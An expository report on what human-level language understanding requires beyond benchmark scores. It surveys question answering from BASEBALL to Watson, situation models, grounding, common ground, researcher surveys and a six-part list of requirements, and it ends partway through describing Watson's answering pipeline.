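# What human-level language understanding requires beyond answering benchmark questions

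## Question answering and understanding: the basic ideas

Question answering, or QA, is the task of returning a short, correct answer to a question asked in ordinary language. Programs have done it since at least 1961, when one called BASEBALL answered questions about American baseball games. Fifty years later IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and experts disagreed about how much of the language in the questions it had understood. Much of that disagreement depends on what "understanding" covers and on which of two things people mean by "human-level".

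### Questions, answers and scores

A QA system takes in a question and returns an answer, usually a few words long. The program BASEBALL took its answers from a table of games. The textbook chapter *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how it worked. Given "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?", the program worked out the grammar of the sentence, then turned each phrase into part of a query. "Where" became "Place = ?", and the rest became "Team = Red Sox", "Month = July" and "Day = 7". It then looked for a game that matched the three known entries and returned the missing place, which is Boston in the textbook's sample record.

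Later systems searched collections of documents. A language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, can often answer without documents, using what it learned in training. Researchers call a system "open book" if it has documents to consult and "closed book" if it has none.

Many questions in this field, such as "Where is the Louvre Museum located?", are factoid questions, meaning questions whose answer is a single fact, usually a name, a date or a thing. "Why do so many people want to see the Mona Lisa?" is not a factoid question, because a good answer would be an explanation, and two good explanations might have few words in common. Factoid questions are popular with researchers partly because they are easy to mark.

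A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare systems. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a benchmark from the task it is meant to measure. A task is a skill one might want a machine to have, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. The Cosmos benchmark is one attempt to measure that skill, using a particular sample of personal stories in English and a particular scoring rule. They point out that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully.

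The scoring rules themselves are simple. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. For answers in free text, researchers commonly use a softer measure called F1, which gives credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system produced. One question in Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google searches, asks when brewers add hops, and its reference answer is "the boiling process". If a system answers "during the boiling process", three of its four words match and it includes every reference word, so P is 0.75, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.86, although exact match scores it 0. The answer "the brewing process" is useless, but two of its three words match, so its F1 is about 0.67. The benchmark score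 is the average F1 over all questions. F1 measures word overlap, so it reflects whether answers make sense only to the extent that sensible answers tend to use the reference answer's words.

### What a reader adds to a text

A man goes into a restaurant and orders a hamburger. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Did he eat the hamburger?

Nearly everyone will answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never states this. The example comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which discusses story-reading programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In a companion story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a generous tip. Readers answer that he ate it, though again no sentence says so.

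Readers supply many details besides the uneaten hamburger. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) drew on psychological studies of reading to sort what a person takes from a story into four kinds: where things are, what happens when, what physically leads to what, and why people act as they do. The restaurant story has examples of all four. At the end, the man is out in the street and the hamburger is presumably still on its plate. He became angry when he saw the food, after he ordered and before he left. The meat was ruined because it was cooked too long. He didn't pay because he thought he owed nothing for inedible food.

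That last explanation takes more knowledge than it seems to. Dunietz and colleagues treat a "why" question as a question about a contrast, such as why the man walked out without paying *rather than* paying and leaving. A full answer is a chain of steps: if he pays, he loses money and has had no meal; if he walks out, he keeps the money; and he would rather keep it. Each step rests on some general fact about people or the world, such as that customers expect edible food in exchange for their money. In their own example, a dog runs out into the rain and straight back into the house, and the chain ends with the fact that most dogs prefer not to get rained on. Nobody would think to write that in a story, and Dunietz and colleagues complain that, for the same reason, hardly anyone thinks to ask about it in a test, so a machine can lack such facts without losing marks.

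A situation model is a representation, in a mind or in a computer, of what a text describes: who is involved, where, when, why and with what result. The reader's situation model of the story includes the hamburger on its plate, though it is nowhere in the text. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) calls understanding "deep" if it builds such models and "shallow" if it draws only on patterns of language use to recognise the words, fit them together and arrive at a rough meaning that a paraphrase would preserve.

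Casto and colleagues draw their evidence from brain imaging. The brain's language areas respond about as strongly to the well-formed nonsense of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog in the park, which suggests that those areas do not check sentences against knowledge of the world. Casto and colleagues propose that deeper understanding depends on other regions. The evidence is good for one network, which people also use to think about other minds. It responds when they read about a character's beliefs, even if nobody asks them a question afterwards. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for most other regions is much weaker, and some studies have found no such effect. They also think shallow understanding may be enough for a good part of daily life, such as half-listening to a spouse's complaints about the day. So people do not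 always understand language deeply, which makes it harder to use them as the standard for machines.

A reader of the restaurant story has also seen, smelled and eaten hamburgers. Grounding is the connection of words to things, perceptions and actions outside the text. Searle used the story to argue that a program could give all the right answers by following rules for rearranging symbols and still lack this connection, whereas any English speaker "knows that 'hamburgers' refers to hamburgers". He presented the argument to artificial-intelligence researchers, who had replies but, by his account, could not agree on which was right.

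Understanding a story also involves working out what its teller means by it. Suppose two coworkers are deciding where to have lunch. One suggests the restaurant on the corner, and the other says, "Last time I went there my hamburger came burnt and I walked out." Taken literally, this is a report about the past, but the first coworker hears a proposal to eat somewhere else. Said to the restaurant's owner, the same sentence would be a complaint, and at a party it might just be a funny story. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from what a sentence literally says to what the speaker means by it in context, and the word also refers to the ability itself. The four kinds of question that Dunietz and colleagues list do not cover this ability. They call their list a lower bound and acknowledge that it leaves out a story's message.

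The lunch conversation also depends on common ground, which is what the partners in a conversation know that they both know and accept. The word "there" refers to a restaurant only because both colleagues know which one they are discussing, and each knows that the other knows. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions.

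Information has to be mutual to count as common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men then know about the visit, but neither knows that the other does. In the second, she writes to them jointly. Her visit becomes common ground, and Fred can say to Barney "We should take her to dinner" without explaining who he means.

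Writers also rely on common ground, but they have to guess at it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that newspaper reporters get no feedback as they write, so they must imagine their audience and infer what it takes for granted. The restaurant story's writer assumed that readers know customers pay for their meals and tip for good service. A reader in a country without tipping would infer very little from the missing tip.

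"Grounding" can mean two different things. Writers on machines and meaning usually use it for the link between a word and what it refers to, such as between "car" and cars. Students of conversation use it for the process by which two speakers make sure they have understood each other, which adds to their common ground. In an exchange reproduced in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina first checks by asking "Have a car?" and answers no only after Roger confirms.

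### Two senses of "human-level"

Jurafsky and Martin write that systems were answering questions at "human-level performance" even before large language models, and they give Watson as the example. "Human-level" here means that the machine scores as well as people on some task, or better. The phrase can also mean having the abilities that people use to do the task. Either is possible without the other. Most people who watch *Jeopardy!* understand the clues but would lose badly to its champions, while a machine might win without understanding them.

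Bowman and Dahl documented the second kind of gap. By 2021 the best systems had long outscored human annotators on SQuAD 2, a widely used reading test, and had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a collection of language tests. Other researchers then wrote simple test cases for the skills these benchmarks were supposed to measure, and the top systems could fail them badly. Bowman and Dahl concluded that the systems had not reached human-level competence at their tasks. Far stronger systems have since replaced those models, so we can't infer from this finding what machines can do now, but it does show that outscoring humans on a benchmark is not enough to establish that a system has the ability being tested.

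The human score can mislead. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. A person taking the test gives their own opinion, but a model trained on thousands of earlier answers can predict the majority's opinion, which is what the answer key records. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found about 20 percent of the items ambiguous across several tests of what one sentence implies about another. If a fifth of a test's items are like this, people split 60 to 40 on them, and everyone gets the rest right, the average person scores 92 percent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92). A model that always guesses the majority view scores 100 percent, eight points higher, without understanding English any better.

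What would it take, beyond a score, to call a system human-level? Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, offer a definition with three conditions. A system has human-level competence at a task if and only if:

- it performs the task correctly;
- it relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant;
- it keeps doing so when the data shift in ways that would not trouble such a speaker.

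They illustrate the second condition with a passage about the philosopher Leo Strauss, which mentions his book on Machiavelli and says that "he" was born in Germany. The question is where the book's author was born. A careful reader connects both the book and "he" to Strauss, and answers Germany. A system could earn the same mark by looking for a place name, because the question asks "where", and picking "Germany" over the other place in the passage because it is closer to the word "born". This is a shortcut, a regularity in a test that lets a system score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

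The third condition is needed because a system could also have memorised the right answers, and even the right method, for a limited set of examples. In the restaurant story, a program might have learned that "angrily" goes with "no". If the story is changed so that the man is starving, eats every blackened bite and then storms out, a human reader has no difficulty, but the program would give the wrong answer. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran a comparable test on questions such as which of two films came out earlier. They replaced "earlier" with "later" and checked whether the system changed its answer accordingly.

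The definition allows mistakes, since people make them too, and does not require a machine to work the way a brain does. A system may even use patterns that no human has noticed, provided that experts would accept them as relevant once they saw them. Ray Choudhury and colleagues give the example of predicting a patient's health, where a system may rely on undiscovered drug interactions but not on the release dates of Marvel films. The standard is a competent reader who is paying attention, which is stricter than everyday reading, because people also skim and guess.

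The definition also covers only one task at a time. A system could satisfy all three conditions for factoid questions and be unable to tell that a colleague wants to eat somewhere else. Understanding language as people do takes a wider set of abilities. Published lists of these abilities can be condensed into six requirements, from grammar and word meaning to learning from what one reads. For any system that answers well, including Watson, we can then ask which requirements it met, and whether its builders could have added the others step by step or would have had to start again with a different kind of machine. The second question is harder. BASEBALL's builders could have extended it by typing in more seasons of games, but this would never have enabled it to work out why a man might leave a restaurant without paying.

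## Which capabilities researchers consider necessary

Some researchers have investigated what understanding requires by polling their colleagues. Others, mostly psychologists, linguists and neuroscientists, have worked out what people do with a sentence and which abilities this takes. The polls are easier to quote, but the conclusions they support depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

### What the surveys asked

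For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure was 67 percent for a model that could also learn from other sources, such as images and sensors. Only 36 percent thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding, even in principle, so some respondents apparently believe that a model can learn things from text that no text-only test would detect.

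The first statement is only about what some model could do, and a "non-trivial sense" of understanding may be far short of the human one. A researcher could consistently agree with it while thinking that the models of 2022 understood nothing. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should use it. The field has no settled usage. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) points out that most people would accept that a human has to understand in order to predict, but that NLP researchers do not all accept this of a language model. Two respondents with the same beliefs about the models could therefore have given opposite answers.

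The result also depends on who responded. The analysis covers 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. Among respondents in the United States, 61 percent agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. US respondents made up 58 percent of the sample, but only 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association are in the US. If the US share of the sample is cut to 35 percent and everyone else's answers stay the same, agreement falls from 51 to around 45 percent. This correction is rough because very few researchers in Asia responded, but it is a reason not to read much into whether the figure is above or below 50 percent.

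In the same survey, only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP. Respondents had guessed that about 47 percent of their colleagues would agree, the largest misjudgement in the survey. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammatical analyses or lists of word senses, would be necessary for some important problems. Both statements are about building useful systems, which may still understand little.

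For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues polled 303 researchers from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, cognitive science and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents selected which of 13 criteria were relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and then which were lacking in current systems such as ChatGPT.

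| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
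| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The questionnaire included short definitions for ten of these capabilities. Respondents were told to use their own definitions of language understanding, creativity and consciousness, so Højer and colleagues left those three out of their main analysis. They were surprised that only 36 percent of respondents found language understanding lacking, and took this as a sign that opinion had shifted since 2022, when it was evenly split.

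That comparison is weak because the 2022 question was about what a text-only model could ever do, while the later survey's was about what existing systems lacked. An unticked box also doesn't mean that the respondent thinks the ability is present. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47 percent of respondents did not tick embodiment as lacking. So we can't conclude that the other 64 percent believed ChatGPT understood language. The respondents were judging the models of late 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

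The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford ran an older and much smaller poll at a conference on machine intelligence on 16 January 2011, a month before Watson's *Jeopardy!* match. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the 35 replies. The questionnaire defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need common sense or social skills. In one question, the institute asked respondents to name a milestone after which they would expect such a machine within five years.

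Many of the answers had nothing to do with language. Respondents proposed a computer emulation of a dog's or monkey's brain, an AI as capable as a toddler or a child of seven or eight, and an AI that does AI research as well as a person. One wanted a single robot that combined simulated cognition with interaction with the environment. The answers that did involve language were usually about conversation or argument, such as winning an Oxford Union-style debate or passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The last question on the same form asked how likely Watson was to win a quiz show, and the median answer was 64.5 percent, but nobody named such a win as a sign that human-level intelligence was close. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt", since the group was small and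 self-selected.

A more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) drew 475 responses. Only 31 percent of respondents, presumably those most interested in robots, chose to answer its questions on embodiment, and three-quarters of them agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, that is, based on explicit rules and symbols.

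None of the four surveys asked directly what understanding language requires, so we have to rely on researchers who have argued for their own accounts.

### Language and the rest of the mind

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing a language's rules, which it calls formal linguistic competence, from using the language to make sense, which it calls functional linguistic competence. These do seem to be separate abilities. "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, while "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense.

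Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that verbs agree with their subjects. They also know that "a days" is wrong but, oddly, "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as reasoning, making requests or flattering someone. According to Mahowald and colleagues, it depends on abilities that are not specific to language, and they discuss four: formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling and social cognition (thinking about other people and their minds).

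Researchers who consider language separate from other kinds of thinking cite evidence from the brain. In scans, the brain's language areas respond when people read, listen or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone else's beliefs. Brain damage suggests the same division. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, have lost almost all ability to speak and to understand language. Some of them can still play chess, do sums, reason about causes and handle complicated social situations. If those abilities depended on the same brain areas as language, the damage should have destroyed them too.

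Mahowald and colleagues used the distinction to warn against two mistakes. One is to assume that whatever produces fluent sentences must also think, though this is usually a safe assumption about people. The other is to assume that a system that reasons badly must also be a poor model of language. They judged the language models of the time, up to GPT-4, to be close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. More recent evidence supports their judgment about formal competence. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) describes informal tests in which people and GPT-5 had to write grammatical but meaningless sentences, and GPT-5 did as well as the adults.

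It is uncertain how much the brain evidence implies about machines. It shows that language and thought can operate separately in adult humans, but not that a machine needs a separate part for each. Mahowald and colleagues say only that humanlike use of language *could* require separate parts. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction itself needs more justification, because language and thought may have developed together in childhood even if adults use different brain mechanisms for them. *Large Language Models* (2023) holds that the distinction is useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain. This seems right for judging machines, because if a system can do well on one and badly on the other, we need to test both.

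Casto and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, tried to describe more exactly what happens outside the brain's language areas. Those areas seem to process only a sentence or so at a time, so for deep understanding they must pass information to other parts of the brain, which Casto and colleagues call exporting. These other parts should also do the same work when no language is involved.

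These researchers expect three kinds of mental model to be built this way, models of minds, objects and places. For example, someone who reads that a man moved wet glue from one piece of wood to another may infer that he scraped it off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together. This is reasoning about physical objects, and some of the brain regions people use for it respond more strongly to verbal problems about physical situations than to those about social ones. The evidence is strongest for models of minds and only preliminary for models of places, where it comes from paragraphs about finding one's way.

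Activity in the right brain region would not prove that someone had understood, since a person listening to muddled directions may try hard to picture the route and fail. Casto and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to tell from behaviour how deeply someone has understood a text. This is a serious problem for assessing machines, because they have no such brain regions to scan.

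Researchers who distinguish formal from functional competence concede that the line is hard to draw where meaning is concerned, because text carries a great deal of information about the world. A system that has only ever read text can learn that people eat hamburgers and that burnt ones make them angry, and it isn't obvious whether this counts as knowing English or knowing about restaurants.

### What knowing a word involves

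Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, use a short conversation to show how much a single word can convey. Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to the reception because of Fred. Todd asks who Fred is, and she replies that Fred is her dog. Todd now understands why she is going home, though she hasn't mentioned feeding Fred, letting him out, or his dislike of being alone.

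In Lake and Murphy's account, which is the usual one in psychology, a word points to a concept, and the concept is part of a person's general knowledge. The word "dog" gives a person access to what they know about dogs. Lake and Murphy reject an older idea in philosophy, that the meaning of "dog" is the set of all dogs. They object that nobody could keep such a set in their head. The set also changes every day, so the word would now mean something entirely different from what it meant thirty years ago, when none of today's dogs had been born.

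Words have to connect to the world somehow, as philosophers have argued. If someone tells you to look for blueberries on the other side of the hill, that helps only if it leads you to a particular kind of fruit. Lake and Murphy think concepts make this connection. People's words are linked to concepts, and those concepts are linked to what people see and do.

They then list five things that a person's knowledge of word meanings makes possible, and that any theory of it must explain:

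1. describing a scene one can perceive, or understanding such a description ("That knife is in the wrong place");
2. choosing words on the basis of one's own desires, goals or plans, as in asking for a knife to cut the butter;
3. responding appropriately to instructions and requests ("Pick up the knife carefully");
4. producing and understanding new combinations of words, such as "apartment dog";
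5. changing one's beliefs because of what one reads or hears, for example on learning that dolphins are mammals.

An ordinary dinner can involve all of these capabilities. Someone notices a dirty knife and says so, and a relative takes the remark as a request and fetches another. The first person wanted a different kind and asks for a butter knife, a phrase the relative can work out even if it is new to him. Then someone tells the children that knives go on the right, and they know this from then on.

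Lake and Murphy present the five conditions as necessary but not sufficient. A system that met them all might still not understand as people do, but one that failed any of them "would fall far short". The conditions are for representing meaning as people do, which Lake and Murphy accept many useful applications don't need. Some conditions are harder to apply to machines than others. A text-only system cannot meet the first by definition, though one that accepts photographs can attempt it. The second requires a speaker with goals. A booking program has the goal of getting someone a flight from New York to Miami, but only because a customer gave it that goal, and people will disagree about whether this is enough.

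### From written text to conversation

Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, sorts uses of language by how far the participants can interact and how much context they share, both of which affect what a listener or reader has to do. The reader of an encyclopedia cannot interrupt and may share no context with the author, so the author has to spell everything out. A parent talking to a small child about a toy on the floor is at the opposite extreme. Children start with this kind of conversation and reach formal writing only later, with years of schooling. NLP research instead started with formal writing, and Schlangen found that in 2023 the large general benchmarks all still tested that kind of language.

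He also gives the closest published account to a complete list of what a person needs in order to understand. The person needs knowledge of the language, knowledge of the world, a situation model, and a record of the discourse, meaning what the text has mentioned. Suppose a company in a story is close to bankruptcy and has no car, and the next sentence is "It was on the verge of collapse." "It" has to refer to the company, because there is no car to refer to. If the company did have a car, "it" could also refer to the car. Finally, the person needs a model of the other person, including what the two of them already share.

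Schlangen names three processes that keep changing these representations during conversation. The partners check that they have understood each other, as Nina did when she asked "Have a car?". They learn, so once a partner has been told a fact and accepted it, others can expect that partner to be able to use it later. They also connect words to the things around them and to each other's gestures.

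In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues distinguished five levels according to how much of the world a system learns from: a limited collection of texts, the text of the internet, perception (such as images and sound), action in an environment, and social interaction. They argued that text alone, however much of it there is, leaves out part of what makes language meaningful. A system at the second level could have read every recipe on the web without ever having seen an onion turn brown. At the third level it could recognise a browned onion in a picture, and at the fourth it could brown one itself. The fifth level adds interaction with other people, which provides reasons to talk about onions.

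Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, cite Bisk's paper when they separate knowledge of how words occur in text from the ability to use meaning in a physical and social context. Their classification of 14 abilities for language models has one entry for the literal meaning of words, sentences and longer texts, and another for pragmatics. They found that, of 15,934 papers on language models published at four major conferences between 2023 and 2025, 22.3 percent directly addressed literal meaning and 21.3 percent addressed reasoning, while six of the 14 abilities each appeared in fewer than 2 percent.

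### The six requirements

These accounts overlap a good deal, although they start variously from brain scans, word meanings and conversation. The six requirements below are this report's own summary of them, and none of the researchers named here proposed the list in this form.

| Requirement | Example from the restaurant story or the lunch conversation | Accounts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grammar and word meaning | Knowing that it was the hamburger, not the man, that arrived burned | Mahowald and colleagues; Lake and Murphy; Schlangen; Fang and colleagues |
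| 2. World knowledge and common sense | Knowing that customers pay for meals and expect to be able to eat them | Mahowald and colleagues; Lake and Murphy; Schlangen |
| 3. A situation model | Keeping track of the man, now in the street, and the hamburger, still on its plate | Mahowald and colleagues; Casto and colleagues; Schlangen |
| 4. Grounding | Connecting "burned" with how charred meat looks, smells and tastes | Lake and Murphy; Casto and colleagues; Schlangen; Bisk and colleagues |
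| 5. Grasp of the speaker's intention and of common ground | Hearing "my hamburger came burnt" as a proposal to eat somewhere else | Mahowald and colleagues; Schlangen; Fang and colleagues |
| 6. Learning from what one reads or is told | Remembering next month not to suggest that restaurant | Lake and Murphy; Schlangen |

Some of the grouping is a matter of judgement. Schlangen's record of the discourse shares a row with the situation model because readers use the two together to work out what "it" or "he" refers to. Lake and Murphy's third condition, responding to requests, falls under two requirements because a listener has to connect the word "knife" to an object to pick up the right one, and has to grasp the speaker's intention to see that a remark about a dirty knife is a request.

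Reasoning is the most obvious omission from these requirements. Mahowald and colleagues include it, and 83 percent of Højer's respondents considered it important for intelligence. Understanding the restaurant story takes some reasoning, since the reader has to infer from a burnt hamburger that the bill went unpaid, but the second and third requirements already cover this as part of building the situation model. Understanding language doesn't require the ability to prove theorems, which many people who understand their own language lack. People with aphasia can also do arithmetic with almost no language left.

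The list also leaves out responsibility, which Schlangen thinks is important. When people tell us that they have understood, they take on a commitment, so we can ask for their reasons and hold them responsible if the reasons turn out to be bad. Schlangen doubts that a machine can take on such a commitment without a human who is responsible for it, and suggests that language models may turn out to be good *models* of understanding without understanding anything themselves. This doubt would apply equally to a machine with all six abilities, so it does not help distinguish one system's abilities from another's.

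### Which requirements are disputed

Hardly anyone disputes the first two requirements. The fourth, grounding, is the most contested.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the classic argument for grounding language in 1990, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells it. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up words forever without finding out what any of them refers to, because every definition leads to more words she doesn't know. Harnad concluded that symbols must at some point connect to something other than symbols. The argument still has many supporters, including defenders of a well-known thought experiment about an octopus, but *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write.

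The main reply is that texts reflect the structure of the world because people wrote them about it, which makes them quite different from a dictionary. Lupyan (2026) argues in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language will acquire a compressed model of the world, including many of the concepts and causal relations that people think with. On this view, a system can learn about the world indirectly, through text.

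Brain studies have not settled whether human understanding is grounded in the body. If people could not understand "kick" without using the parts of the brain that move their legs, that would be strong evidence that it is. In a well-known experiment that Casto and colleagues describe, reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas at or next to those that control the mouth, arm and leg respectively. Many later studies also found that language activates motor areas, but some of the effects that first supported the idea depended strongly on the task or context, and others failed to replicate. Although Casto and colleagues favour a role for the senses and movement in deep understanding, they conclude that these failures call into question, or at least complicate, the claim that understanding is always and necessarily grounded in perception and movement.

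Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that words must connect to something outside language, that this connection must come through one's own senses, and that it requires a body. The surveys suggest that researchers separate the last two. Among Højer's respondents, 63 percent considered perception important for intelligence, but only 23 percent said the same of embodiment. In the 2022 survey, agreement that a model could understand language was 16 points higher when the model had images and other data to learn from, so this kind of input made the difference for a sizeable minority. The first claim is the least demanding and the best supported. The evidence for requiring a body is much weaker, and a system that learns from photographs and video may already have some of what Harnad asked for.

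Most researchers agree that people build situation models, the third requirement, but it is less clear what would show that a machine has one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a framework in which the same machine can count as understanding on some accounts but not on others, because the stricter accounts require suitable internal representations as well as good answers. Some researchers therefore look inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest, a model has a concept, meaning that its internal activity represents many different appearances of one thing in the same way. At the next, it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes in the world. At the highest, it relies on a compact procedure that links facts instead of memorising each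 one separately. The middle level is close to a situation model. Their definitions do not mention a body or a conversation partner, so anyone who accepts them as an account of understanding has reason to doubt the fourth and fifth requirements.

Whether the fifth requirement applies depends on the kind of language. Schlangen allows that a reader may be able to understand some texts without thinking about the author, and a bus timetable is presumably one of them. This becomes less plausible the closer language comes to face-to-face talk, so a system that has to understand everything people say to each other would need to meet the fifth requirement.

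The sixth capability, learning, may not be necessary for understanding a particular sentence. Someone whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories can follow a story while she hears it, and it would be odd to say she doesn't understand it because she will have forgotten it by the next day. But learning is necessary for much of what people use language for. If a colleague agrees over lunch that the corner restaurant is terrible and suggests it again the next day, he understood the conversation well enough, but it didn't affect what he did.

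## Watson on Jeopardy!: how it answered and what it lacked

IBM's Watson is a good first case for the six requirements because its builders published a detailed account of how it worked, and because the game they built it for seems to call for several of them. On *Jeopardy!*, three contestants face a board of clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, and the first contestant to press a buzzer after he finishes may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong answer subtracts it and lets the others try. The clues cover almost any subject and are full of puns, hints and allusions. As a formality, contestants must phrase their answers as questions, such as "What is Chicago?"

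*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown et al., 2010), the IBM team's overview of the project, classes most of the clues as factoid questions. Since wrong answers cost money, a contestant also has to know when not to answer. The team therefore reported both the percentage of clues that a system attempted and its precision, the percentage of those attempts that were right. Precision depends heavily on the system's confidence estimate, which is how likely it rates its answer to be right. Suppose two systems can each answer 40 clues out of 100, and each attempts only the 50 it is most confident about. If one system's confidence estimates are perfect, its 50 will include all 40 that it can answer, giving a precision of 80 percent. If the other's estimates are worthless, it will get about 20 of its 50 right, a precision of 40 percent.

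In nearly 2,000 past games of *Jeopardy!*, winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 percent on average and got 92 percent of those right. IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years and which ranked among the top five or so in the evaluations of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. When it answered all of them, it got 13 percent right. On the 5 percent of clues where its confidence was highest, it got only 47 percent right.

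IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that depend on pictures, sound or video, such as a photograph of a B-52 bomber for contestants to name. They also left out clues that need a spoken explanation from the host. In the category "Decode the Postal Codes", for example, he explains that each word consists of two postal abbreviations, so "Vain" stands for Virginia and Indiana. Leaving these clues out was fair for a game show, but the photographs would have tested grounding, and the host's explanations would have tested whether Watson could learn a new task from spoken instructions.

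### From clue to answer

Watson had no internet connection during play, so the team had to collect its source texts in advance. They began with sources such as encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles and literary works. Software then found related pages on the web, cut them into self-contained passages and kept the most informative ones. Watson's architecture, which IBM called DeepQA, processed each clue in several stages.

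Watson started by analysing the question. Various programs parsed the grammar and picked out names, dates and relations. They also identified the focus, which is the part of the clue that an answer can replace to make a statement. In "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He", and replacing it with a name gives a claim that Watson could check against its texts. The programs also found the answer type, a word in the clue that indicates what kind of thing the answer is. In a clue about a chess "maneuver" involving two pieces of the same color, the answer type is "maneuver" and the answer is castling. Ferrucci and colleagues treated the answer type only as a word at this stage, without giving it a meaning. They found 2,500 different types in a sample of 20,000 clues, and the 200 most frequent covered less than half of the sample, so hand-written rules for the common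 types would not have been enough.

Watson could break a complicated clue into simpler parts. Given a clue about the northernmost of the four countries without US diplomatic relations, it could first look for the four countries (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then for the one farthest north.

Watson could also turn part of a clue into a database query, much as BASEBALL did in 1961. From a clue about the states you might enter by crossing Florida's northern border, it could extract the relation borders(Florida, ?x, north). But *Jeopardy!* clues involve so many relations, expressed in so many ways, that Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of them by database lookup alone. For the rest, it relied mainly on searching text.

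The search stage produced several hundred candidate answers, such as the titles of encyclopedia articles and the names in a passage. The aim was to avoid missing the right answer, even if this meant collecting many wrong ones. The team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues; later stages could not recover it for the other 15 percent.

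A quick check, which the team called soft filtering, then reduced the candidates to roughly 100. It might, for instance, estimate how likely each candidate was to be the right type of answer. Watson then added each remaining candidate to the query and searched again for passages that mentioned it together with words from the clue. More than 50 scoring programs rated how well this evidence supported each candidate.

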